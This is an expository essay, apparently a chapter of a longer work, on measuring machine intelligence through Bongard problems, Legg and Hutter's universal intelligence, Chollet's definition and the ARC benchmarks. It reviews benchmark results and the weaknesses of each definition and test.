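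Linhares also presents a puzzle, L2, in which the same drawing appears on both sides. The rule is "one line segment" against "two line segments", and the repeated drawing can be read either way. He admits that this stretches the definition of a Bongard problem, but it makes his point clearly, because no description of that drawing by itself could be true on one side and false on the other.

Experience affects how people divide up a scene. Problem 52 uses arrows, which people learn to follow in infancy. Problem 64 is hard for most people, but Linhares imagines a sonar operator who is used to seeing ovals as submarines, crosses as mines and small circles as whales. The operator would notice immediately that the submarines are heading for the mines on one side and for the whales on the other. Linhares thinks such knowledge helps people but isn't essential.

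Linhares's argument implies that the answer to a Bongard problem depends partly on the drawings and partly on the solver, though he still calls "triangles versus quadrangles" the right answer to problem 96 "by any human standard". Two solvers who reason equally well might get different scores because different shapes and relations come readily to each of them. A machine's low score could therefore mean that it reasons badly or that it divides up the scene in an unfamiliar way.

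### Agreement as the answer key

The usual defence of the puzzles is that people agree on the answers. Depeweg and colleagues argue that people might agree because Bongard chose his drawings to communicate a particular rule. In problem 71, he varied the shapes and the number of figures to exclude narrower rules. In problem 21, every drawing on one side contains a small figure, and one of them contains only small figures. Without that drawing, a solver might think that large figures had to be present too. On this view, the right answer is the rule Bongard meant, and the test is well-defined if people can work out what that rule was.

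How often people find Bongard's rule for a problem depends on who they are and how long they try. In a laboratory study by Depeweg's group, five university students found it for an average of 42 out of 49 problems. They had to spend two minutes on a problem before they could skip it. Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave the same problems to twenty people online, who found the rule for an average of 20. These participants came from a wider range of backgrounds and gave up after 49 seconds on average.

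All twenty online participants solved problem 84, and eighteen solved problem 8, where the figures are on the right in one set and on the left in the other. None of them gave the expected answer to problem 4, which contrasts convex and concave shapes, but three of the eight AI models in the study gave it in two of three attempts. The graders accepted only Bongard's own rules, so some of the "wrong" answers may have fitted all twelve drawings.

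Agreement is therefore enough to settle the answer to problem 84, but the official answer to problem 4 rests mainly on Bongard's authority. A benchmark maker could keep only the puzzles that most people answer the same way. Those puzzles would have well-defined answers, but the score would measure how well a system can guess what a person meant, which takes a good deal of shared human habit as well as reasoning.

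### Programs that search for a rule

In the 1990s Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, researchers at the Japanese company NTT, wrote RF4, a program that searched for logical formulas to separate the two sides of each problem. It solved 41 of the hundred problems, but only after people had done the part that Linhares considers essential, translating the drawings into lists of circles, polygons and lines with their sizes and positions.

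Harry Foundalis wanted a program that started from the images. In *Research on the Bongard Problems*, he calls the puzzles a gateway to the foundations of cognition, meaning principles as basic to cognitive science as Newton's laws are to physics. Depeweg and colleagues report that his program Phaeaco, the subject of his 2006 doctoral dissertation at Indiana University, could reliably solve only about 10 of the hundred problems and could express only a limited range of rules. The drop from 41 to 10 suggests that hand-coding the drawings removes much of the difficulty, though the two programs differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

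Depeweg and colleagues also started from images, though they used clean, high-resolution versions. Their program first groups connected pixels into figures and measures properties such as position, size and elongation. It then builds candidate rules in a small formal language. For example, the expression

\>(SOLID(FIGURES), OUTLINE(FIGURES))

means that a drawing contains more solid figures than outlined ones, which is the rule for one side of problem 27. To rank the candidates, the program uses Bayes' rule,

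P(R | E) ∝ P(E | R) · P(R)

where R is a rule and E is the set of twelve drawings. The prior, P(R), favours short rules and rules that use the same parts repeatedly. The likelihood, P(E | R), is zero unless the rule is true of all six drawings on its side and false of the other six.

The drawings must also be informative about the rule. If a rule mentions triangles, for example, at least one triangle has to appear. This builds into the mathematics the assumption that Bongard chose his drawings to communicate the rule, since he would be unlikely to illustrate a rule about triangles without drawing any. It also greatly reduces the number of rules to search. The program collects 300,000 samples for each problem and gives the most frequent rules as its answers.

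Depeweg and colleagues tested their program on 39 problems. They left out those that involve overlapping figures, need knowledge of the world (such as recognising letters), or have answers that their language can't express. All three researchers judged the program's answers reasonable on 35 of the 39. On the other four, the program found Bongard's rule but ranked a shorter rule higher. They concluded that the program was far from solving the whole collection but had solved a larger share than any before it, which is true if one excludes RF4, whose input was coded by hand.

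The language Depeweg and colleagues gave their program has no word for "quadrangle", so its top answer for the right side of problem 6 was that the figures have more corners than those on the left. The researchers accepted this answer, but a grader who insisted on Bongard's rule might not.

The program also decides what the figures are before it considers any rule, a procedure that Linhares says cannot work in general. The 39 problems include none of the five he used to illustrate the difficulty (85, 87, 91, 96 and 97). The result shows that the procedure works when the objects are easy to pick out, but it does not affect his argument about the remaining problems.

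### What changes when the solver need not state a rule

A hundred puzzles are too few to train a modern neural network, and someone has to grade the written answers. Bongard-LOGO, which Weili Nie and colleagues released in 2020, avoids both difficulties. It contains 12,000 machine-made puzzles, based on 627 categories of shape and 25 abstract attributes. The system assigns a new drawing to one side of the puzzle instead of stating the rule. Nie and colleagues called it a benchmark for "human-level concept learning and reasoning".

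The new format is easier to score but tests less. A system that guesses will be right half the time. A system can also succeed with the wrong rule. If every new drawing in problem 6 were a triangle or a quadrangle, "more corners" would always sort the drawings the same way as Bongard's answer. Because the generator uses a fixed set of shapes and attributes, its puzzles rarely require a solver to form a new visual idea. In Bongard's problem 19, by contrast, the solver has to notice that each shape has a narrow "neck", which is horizontal on one side of the puzzle and vertical on the other. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) consider this need to invent new features the essence of a Bongard problem.

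*Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o did poorly on Bongard-LOGO compared with a simple method based on support vector machines, a standard technique for drawing a boundary between two classes. The drawings may have been too unlike GPT-4o's training images. Still, Bongard designed his puzzles to expose the limits of classifying by boundaries, and in the yes-or-no format a boundary-drawing method beat a model that can at least try to explain its answer.

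The options in a multiple-choice test can reveal the answer. Odouard and Mitchell's *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* describes this flaw in RAVEN, a computer-generated set of puzzles in which the solver picks the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. The generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large grey square, the wrong ones might be a small grey square, a large black square and a large grey circle. Most of these options are large, most are grey and most are square, so choosing the most common size, colour and shape gives the answer. Neural networks given the options without the puzzle scored over 90%.

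Wüst and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, which take both images and text, on Bongard's own hundred problems in three formats. The models had to state the two rules, then choose the right pair of rules from all hundred pairs in the collection, and finally choose from only ten. The table shows how many problems four of the models solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | States the rule | Chooses from 100 | Chooses from 10 |
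|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |

Blind guessing cannot explain the last column. If o1 had solved 43 problems and guessed the other 57 from ten options each, it would have scored about 49, but it scored 91. It might have recognised some rules that it couldn't put into words, but that wouldn't explain why it found only 57 when the right rule was among a hundred options. Elimination probably explains much of the difference, since a model can reject a rule about spirals if it sees no spirals. Wüst and colleagues say that the improvement does not conclusively demonstrate an understanding of the concepts.

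They also gave the models Bongard's rules and asked which side's rule applied to each drawing. The best model on this task, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified all twelve drawings correctly in only 30 problems. Claude and GPT-4o almost always answered "clockwise" when shown spirals. When allowed to propose twenty rules per problem, o1 included the right one for 72 problems. It solved 44 problems in at least two of three open attempts, but passed the other two tests on only 14 of those.

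Oddly, a model can state a rule but fail to apply it to the puzzle's drawings. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models infer a likely rule from the whole set without checking each drawing. Memorised answers would produce the same pattern. Bongard's solutions are on the web, and Wüst and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have been in the training data.

They conclude that poor perception is a key reason the models fail and that there is a significant gap between the models and people. The evidence for the gap is mixed. The average participant solved about 47 of 99 problems, only slightly more than o1's 43 of 100, though the best participant solved 68. The gap is clearer on spatial problems, where every model solved fewer than a quarter and the best participants solved more than 60%.

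### Results from 2026

Langenfeld and colleagues raised a model's score on the original puzzles by having it write programs to test its proposed rules. The model proposes twelve rules, then writes short Python programs that classify drawings according to each one. A separate procedure adjusts the numerical thresholds, such as how long and thin a shape must be to count as "elongated". If no program classifies at least 90% of the example drawings correctly, the system goes back to reasoning in words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 51 problems with this method and 44 without it. The average participant solved 47, and the top five people averaged 63 or so. The model also saw Bongard's answers to three other problems each time it proposed rules, which may have taught it the kind of answer he had in mind.

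To check for memorisation, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the left and right sides, and accuracy hardly changed (83.5% before, 83.8% after). But they did this on the task in which the model receives the rule and only has to sort drawings, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model had memorised the rules. Companies have also released several generations of models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so 51 is a poor guide to what the best current systems could do.

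*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) addresses the problem of rival rules by turning the puzzle into a game. The player sees one scene that follows a hidden rule and one that doesn't, then builds new scenes and predicts whether each will follow the rule. A correct prediction earns a guess at the rule, and a wrong guess brings a counterexample. A player torn between "quadrangles" and "more corners" could, in effect, test a pentagon. To win, the player must state a rule logically equivalent to the hidden one.

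People won 73.3% of their games on a subset of the 22 rules, while an agent based on GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, won 44.5% on the full set. The people's predictions were right only 53.9% of the time, barely above chance, so the ability to label scenes is a poor substitute for finding the rule. A program given the designers' rule language and a vision system trained on the scenes won 95.5%, failing only on the one rule its language could not express. Much of the difficulty evidently comes from not knowing in advance which concepts matter.

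Leading models still had trouble with perception in mid-2026, at least on some tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six of them on 85 visual items that are not Bongard problems. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. No model solved more than one in five of the items that involved counting connected shapes, although Depeweg's program finds connected figures with a standard image-processing routine.

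The format still matters a great deal with a newer model. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) generated 108,797 Bongard-style puzzles from 62 basic rules and tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol without training it on them. On puzzles that combine two rules, the model picked the right answer from a list 84.09% of the time but stated it correctly only 5.31% of the time. When Xu and colleagues told it the rule and asked for a program to draw new examples, 83.40% of the resulting scenes were correct. The model could usually work with a rule it was given, so its main difficulty was finding the rule in the pictures.

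The 5.31% may be too low. A small language model graded the answers against the official rule, so it could have rejected other rules that also fit. It agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample, but this is weak evidence that it graded well, because nearly every answer was wrong and a grader that rejected everything would have agreed about as often. However, the puzzles include near-misses that satisfy only one of the two combined rules, which excludes many simpler alternative rules.

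Xu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, UniLIP-3B, on their puzzles. On the same combined rules, whose parts it had not seen together in training, it chose the right answer 66.00% of the time and stated the rule correctly 16.46% of the time. GPT-6-Sol therefore does much better than UniLIP-3B on multiple choice but much worse at stating the rule, which is what Bongard asked solvers to do.

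## Two formal definitions of intelligence and the tests made from them

Bongard relied on his own judgement to choose his hundred puzzles, and the official answer to problem 4 has no other basis. A mathematical definition of intelligence might do better if it settled which items belong in a test and how much each should count. At least two such definitions exist, and researchers have built tests from both.

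### Every environment, weighted by simplicity

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed dozens of informal definitions into the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, such as a maze, a slot machine or an opponent at chess. After each action it returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

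Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π)

where E is the set of all these environments, μ is one of them, and V_μ(π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in it. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A typical random string of a trillion digits has no description much shorter than itself.

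The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of program halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The weights have to differ because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 on an IQ test, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. The theory gives a general answer to this problem of rival rules by giving simple environments most of the weight, so an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average.

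Deep Blue scores very low under the definition, because chess is a single, fairly complicated environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward does better, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment that fits its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

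No computer can run AIXI, and no program can calculate K for every environment, so Legg and Hutter offer a definition and leave the test for later. They compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which rules out every possible pattern, although a practical test can check for only some of them.

### Changing the machine changes the ranking

The sum includes every computable environment and weights each by program length, but the designer still has to choose a "reference machine", the computer on which the programs run. K, the length of the shortest program for an environment, depends on that choice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) illustrates this with two programming languages. If the reference machine resembles Lisp, a language built around lists, environments that involve lists have short programs. If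 it resembles Prolog, which works with logical rules, environments with a logical structure have short programs.

Suppose there were only two environments. List world rewards agents for rearranging lists, and rule world rewards them for drawing logical conclusions. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in list world and 0.2 in rule world, while agent B's is 0.2 in list world and 0.9 in rule world. On the Lisp-like machine, the shortest program for list world is 2 bits long and the shortest for rule world is 4. On the Prolog-like machine, list world takes 4 bits and rule world takes 2.

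| Reference machine | Weight of list world | Weight of rule world | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp-like | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| Prolog-like | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.106 | 0.238 |

Agent A is more than twice as intelligent as agent B on the first machine but less than half as intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Any universal computer can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that interpreter. A constant like this is harmless for some purposes, but *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula. An interpreter of just 30 bits can therefore change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion. Legg and Hutter knew that a new reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly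 intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how much the scores depend on the choice of weights. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One choice leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", with no reward. They then give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. If AIXI's first move leads to hell, AIXI ranks among the least intelligent agents. A more elaborate construction can bring any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

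Leike and Hutter agree that such a machine is unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to do so by looking at how easily universal machines can simulate one another. He hoped that a long-run distribution over the machines would favor some of them, but he proved that this distribution does not exist. We could require a short interpreter between our machine and some standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard. Rigging the machine also takes only a small change, since making the program for each ordinary environment about ten bits longer reduces its weight to a thousandth.

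Legg and Veness's better reply is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. A very powerful agent would then learn which kinds of environment count most under the chosen machine, and would score well whichever machine was chosen. They accept that the ranking of more limited agents, including every agent built so far, would still depend on that choice.

Even with a sensible reference machine, the test gives simple environments most of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. Most problems that people would call hard need much longer descriptions than that, so they would barely affect the score. The definition determines the test items only after someone has picked a reference machine, so choosing the machine indirectly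 chooses the items.

### Random programs as test items

How much this matters in practice is partly an empirical question, and Legg and Veness built a test to investigate it, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that writes a random value. They generate programs at random and use each one as an environment. A program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the sampling itself gives shorter programs more weight. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled environments.

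Some random programs never stop, and no procedure can always identify them. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They also run each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. The weakest acts at random, and the strongest, MC-AIXI, is a workable approximation to AIXI. When the agents had 100,000 turns in each environment, their scores were in the expected order. MC-AIXI did worse in shorter runs, apparently because it needs time to build its complicated picture of the world. Using 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols in the language instead of 5 made no qualitative difference.

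That is mildly reassuring about the reference machine, but these variants are all closely related, and Legg and Veness call their result a single data point. They also judged the test by whether it ranked the agents as they had expected. That is a sensible check, but they based the expectation on their knowledge of the agents, not on the formula.

The other well-known experiment had a less convenient result. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same test to twenty people from a university department and to Q-learning, a simple standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The test had seven small worlds of three to nine cells. In each world, two characters, which the researchers called Good and Evil, moved in a repeating pattern and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they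 visited. The player had to work out which character was Good and then follow it. The researchers gave the characters neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have helped the people but not the algorithm.

On a scale from −1 to 1, people earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference well within chance. Both did worse when the characters followed more complex patterns (correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning), so the theory's definition of complexity captured some of what makes a world hard.

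Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, remarking that they "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent". They had tuned the algorithm beforehand by trying 400 combinations of settings, which helped it. But they thought the weighting might be the deeper problem, because a test dominated by simple patterns gives agents little chance to build on earlier knowledge or deal with others that react to them. Legg and Veness blamed the environments, which differed greatly from the definition because they came from small random maps rather than programs in a universal language.

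Either explanation could be right. What interests me less than the cause is how quickly everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

 

Legg and Hutter had suggested in 2007 that people might not have much universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. If their formula defines intelligence, a tie between people and Q-learning would be evidence that people are no more intelligent than Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues treated it as a fault in the test. They were probably right, just as an instrument maker would be right to reject a thermometer that gave the same reading in ice and in steam. But this means that they had an idea of intelligence before they had the formula, and trusted that idea more than the formula.

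### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that it is a mistake to look for an absolute scale of intelligence. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, climb and swim, which is a wide range for a body that evolved on the savanna, but no amount of fitness would let anyone survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence has to start from a chosen range of tasks, and that the only range we can sensibly use at present is the human one.

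Chollet also objects to measuring skill, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and we can infer a general ability to learn. Deep Blue's engineers built its chess skill into it, so its play isn't evidence of that ability. He therefore measures how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for.

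In his set-up, the system first trains on some examples of a task and writes a "skill program" for it. The program then faces new situations without any further help. The skill is a property of the program, while the intelligence is a property of the system that wrote it. In slightly simplified notation, the system's intelligence over a range of tasks is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

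Here θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving task T, and ω_T is the value someone places on solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability. If training often fails, these probabilities add up to less than 1 and the score falls.

GD, P and E stand for generalization difficulty, priors and experience. To define them, Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity, which he writes as H. H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and H(Sol | X) is the length still needed if one already has X. The generalization difficulty is

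GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

where TrainSol is the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly and IS₀ is the system before training. If TrainSol also works on the new situations, nothing is missing and the difficulty is 0. If TrainSol and the system's built-in knowledge are no help at all, it is 1. (Chollet's wording describes GD as the share of the solution that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and the rest of his discussion fits the formula.)

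The priors are the share of the solution that the system has before it starts:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A system that knows the kings of France pays almost nothing for it when the task is chess.

Experience is the relevant information that the training data offer at each step t and that the system does not yet have:

E = Σ_t [H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t)] / H(Sol)

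Suppose a fast learner gets all it needs from the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, while a slow one needs all hundred. The last ninety steps contain nothing new for the fast learner, so they add nothing to its E. For the slow learner, every step counts, including the repetitions, so its E can exceed 1.

Now take two systems and a single task, with the task's value and skill level set so that ω_T · θ_T = 1. Both systems always reach the required skill, both face a difficulty of 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.1. The fast learner has an experience of 0.3 and the slow learner has 1.5. Their scores are

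0.8 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2.0 and 0.8 / (0.1 + 1.5) = 0.5

so the fast learner is four times as intelligent, although both end up with the same skill. If the fast learner reached that skill in only half of its training runs, its score would be 1.0.

Giving both systems the same difficulty is an assumption, because GD depends on the knowledge each system starts with. Relevant built-in knowledge tends to lower a system's intelligence score in two ways, by reducing the difficulty and by raising the priors. The adding program from the hundred-item test is an extreme case. It has addition built in, so its difficulty on addition and its intelligence score are both close to zero.

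### What the second definition leaves open

Like Legg and Hutter's weights, the task values ω_T can determine which system ranks higher. If a second task reversed the two scores, giving the first system 0.5 and the second 2.0, the system that did better on the more highly valued task would rank higher. Someone still has to choose these values, but Chollet says openly that they are subjective and define the frame of reference, which makes the choice more explicit than an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

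H also depends on the choice of reference machine. If the solution to a task is a short program, a different machine could add a few dozen bits and change all three fractions considerably. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) traces Chollet's definition back to Legg and Hutter's and calls both "highly subjective", because they treat intelligence as a property of software that acts on the world through some interpreter.

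*On the universal definition of intelligence* objects that measuring intelligence by learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't quite assume this, but it does reduce a learning curve to a single number at a single skill level, θ_T. A system that learns quickly at first and then stalls might therefore outscore another system when θ_T is low but not when it is high. The same essay also raises the question of whether to test learning from examples with right answers or learning by exploring without them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is generally sympathetic and accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence, but expresses doubt that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. Chollet would not disagree much, since he presents his definition as one useful option among many valid ones.

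In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published the C-test, which consists of letter sequences to continue or complete. One of the easier items is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where two sequences alternate and the answer is g. They rated each item's complexity with a computable variant of K that also accounts for running time, giving 9 for the first and 12 for the second. They kept only sequences with one explanation clearly simpler than the rest, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's intentions and the choice of machine matters less. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test by 2007, but they considered it a weakness that the test-taker only watches and never acts. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that relatively simple programs can do well on items of this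 kind.

By Chollet's formula, the C-test's items have almost no value as measures of intelligence, because the simplest program that fits the visible letters also gives the right continuation, so the generalization difficulty is zero. Chollet wants tasks on which the simplest program that fits the earlier examples fails on new ones. In his example, a program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and that 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails on the next one, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. However, Chollet had to stipulate the label of −0.1, and if he had chosen "false", the short rule would have been right.

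So although the two theories share the mathematics of program length, one leads to puzzles whose simplest rule is correct and the other to puzzles whose simplest rule fails. The mathematics doesn't determine which kind better reveals intelligence.

### From the definition to coloured grids

Chollet published his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in the same paper. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to construct the second, choosing its height, its width and the colour of every cell.

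ARC has 1,000 tasks, each with its own rule. In one, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the solver has to count the objects of each kind and pick the most common. In a third, the solver has to continue a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle. Chollet released 400 tasks for training and 400 for public evaluation, and kept 200 private.

The tasks draw on core knowledge, the basic notions that people have at birth or acquire very early, according to a theory in developmental psychology. Chollet uses four groups of these notions. The first concerns objects, which hold together, persist when hidden, and affect one another by contact. The second concerns agents that pursue goals. The third covers small numbers, with simple addition and comparison, and the fourth covers basic geometry, such as inside and outside, symmetry and distance. ARC excludes words, pictures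 of real things and even arrows, because people have to learn what these mean.

The reason for this rule is that nobody can calculate P, the term in the formula for how much relevant knowledge a person or machine brings to a task. But if all the test-takers start with about the same knowledge, P is about the same for each and has little effect on the comparison. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the example of tasks in written English, which would disadvantage people who don't speak the language and any AI system without extensive training on text.

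Chollet chose other features of ARC for similar reasons. The table lists the definition's requirements and the features he chose to meet them.

| Part of the formula | What the definition requires | What Chollet chose |
|---|---|---|
| Range and value of tasks | A stated range, with a value for each task | Grid puzzles, all of equal value |
| Required skill | A fixed level that counts as a solution | Every cell correct, within three attempts |
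| Generalization difficulty | Situations that training does not already settle | Hand-made tasks with new rules, some of them secret |
| Priors | Known starting knowledge, similar for all | Core knowledge |
| Experience | A limited amount of relevant data | A few examples per task |

The entries in the middle column follow from the definition, while those on the right are the designer's judgements. A different designer could have met the same requirements with sounds, physical objects or unfamiliar games. Chollet suggests one alternative in which a system trained on one video game has to learn several related games that its developers have never seen, and the score depends on how much practice it needs.

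Secrecy is the best-supported feature. A developer who knows the tasks can solve them and write the solutions into the program, so the tasks have to be new to the developer as well as to the system. Chollet wrote most of the tasks by hand for the same reason. If a single generator produced them, as in the C-test, a developer could work out how it operates and then solve every task it could produce.

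Core knowledge is a weaker choice of priors than it looks. The definition requires shared priors but doesn't specify which ones, and Chollet concedes that psychologists haven't established exactly what people are born with. It is hard to tell, for instance, whether a sense of how a line should bounce off an obstacle is innate or comes from years of watching balls. It is also unclear whether the grids need all four groups of priors. The grids don't show time passing, and Chollet thinks the notion of goals may be useful but not strictly necessary.

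ARC Prize also describes its benchmarks as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". "Easy for Humans" has some basis in Chollet's view that human abilities should set the range of tasks, but "Hard for AI" has no basis in the formula, where a task's value and difficulty don't depend on how current AI systems in general perform. Choosing tasks that are hard for AI is a reasonable way to find out what today's machines lack. But if designers look for tasks that machines fail, low initial scores reflect that search as well as any lack of intelligence.

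### A score without the formula

An ARC score is the percentage of tasks solved and includes no estimate of difficulty, priors or experience. If the fast and the slow learner from the worked example both solve a task, each gets one point, so the score doesn't reflect the fourfold difference between them. *Artificiality's First Exam* says Chollet's formalism "plays no operative role in the test".

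This was almost unavoidable, because H, like K, can't be calculated. Chollet lists the consequences among ARC's weaknesses. He had no measure of how much generalization the tasks demand, and hoped to estimate it later from how well people do on each one. The simplest rule that fits the examples may usually be the right one, in which case the tasks would have little generalization difficulty by his formula. He also had no evidence yet that scores predict anything outside the test. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task, which shows that the tasks are possible but is weak evidence of how a typical person would do.

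Researchers can measure difficulty in a small enough world. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) describes a family of artificial worlds whose behaviour comes from combinations of known rules. The researchers hold some rules back during training, and the number and choice of these rules determine the difficulty. But they consider even the hardest level only a small step towards the broad generalization that Chollet had in mind.

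Chollet suggests a less drastic improvement, in which a solver could ask for new examples of a task, answer them and receive feedback until its answers were reliably right. The score would be the amount of feedback it needed. This would still leave out priors and difficulty, but it would measure something close to experience and distinguish fast learners from slow ones.

The missing terms matter most for the systems that people now test. Chollet wrote that a benchmark of this kind should not be used on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. A large language model has read far more than core knowledge, including descriptions of puzzles and a great deal of computer code. Much of that is irrelevant to coloured grids and would not count against the model in the formula. Whatever is relevant should count against it, but the ARC score cannot account for this. Nor can it account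 for practice. Developers have produced practice puzzles in bulk, although Chollet had believed that ARC's tasks did not lend themselves to mass production and that nobody could therefore use training data to get a high score.

Chollet defends using ARC anyway because people's scores on intelligence tests, which resemble ARC, predict how well they do at a wide range of mental tasks. He also argues that a machine that solved ARC at the human level would share our core knowledge, so it should be able to learn a similar range of things. We could then teach it complex tasks with a handful of demonstrations. He calls these claims "highly speculative" and says they may prove as wrong as the hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to progress in thinking generally.

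Chollet's own objection about chess also applies to the first part. Test scores predict a person's other abilities because people acquire skills in similar ways, but machines may acquire them differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The second part assumes that a machine must use core knowledge to solve the puzzles, but it might have found another way.

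Chollet answers that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. Chess doesn't meet this condition, but a collection of puzzles that each have a new rule might, because the solver has to learn something new in each one. This is the best argument for ARC, and it makes the secret tasks important for much more than guarding against leaked answers. If the rules are new to both the system and its developers, a high score is evidence of learning. Once developers can anticipate the kinds of rule that will come up and train a system on thousands of similar puzzles, solving ARC becomes a skill like chess.

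## How the three ARC benchmarks were beaten

Chollet's 2019 collection of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, went unbeaten for about five years, and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, for little more than one. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games, came out in March 2026, and by September a model had scored 99.9% on it. Each version was based on a guess about what machines still lacked, so when a model beat a version, either machines had acquired the missing ability or the guess was wrong.

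### Program search, test-time training and o3

The first contest on the puzzles drew 913 teams in 2020. The winning program solved about 20% of the private set by brute force, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the latest version. It had a hand-written library of simple operations on grids, such as rotating a shape or changing a colour. For each puzzle, the program tried combinations of operations until one turned every example input into its output, then applied that combination to the test grid. With a library of a hundred operations, the number of possible sequences grows from 10,000 for two operations to 100 million for four.

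This style of program dominated for three more years. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the benchmark's second version, reports that the best ARC score was still around 34% in early 2024, even though companies had scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold over roughly the same period.

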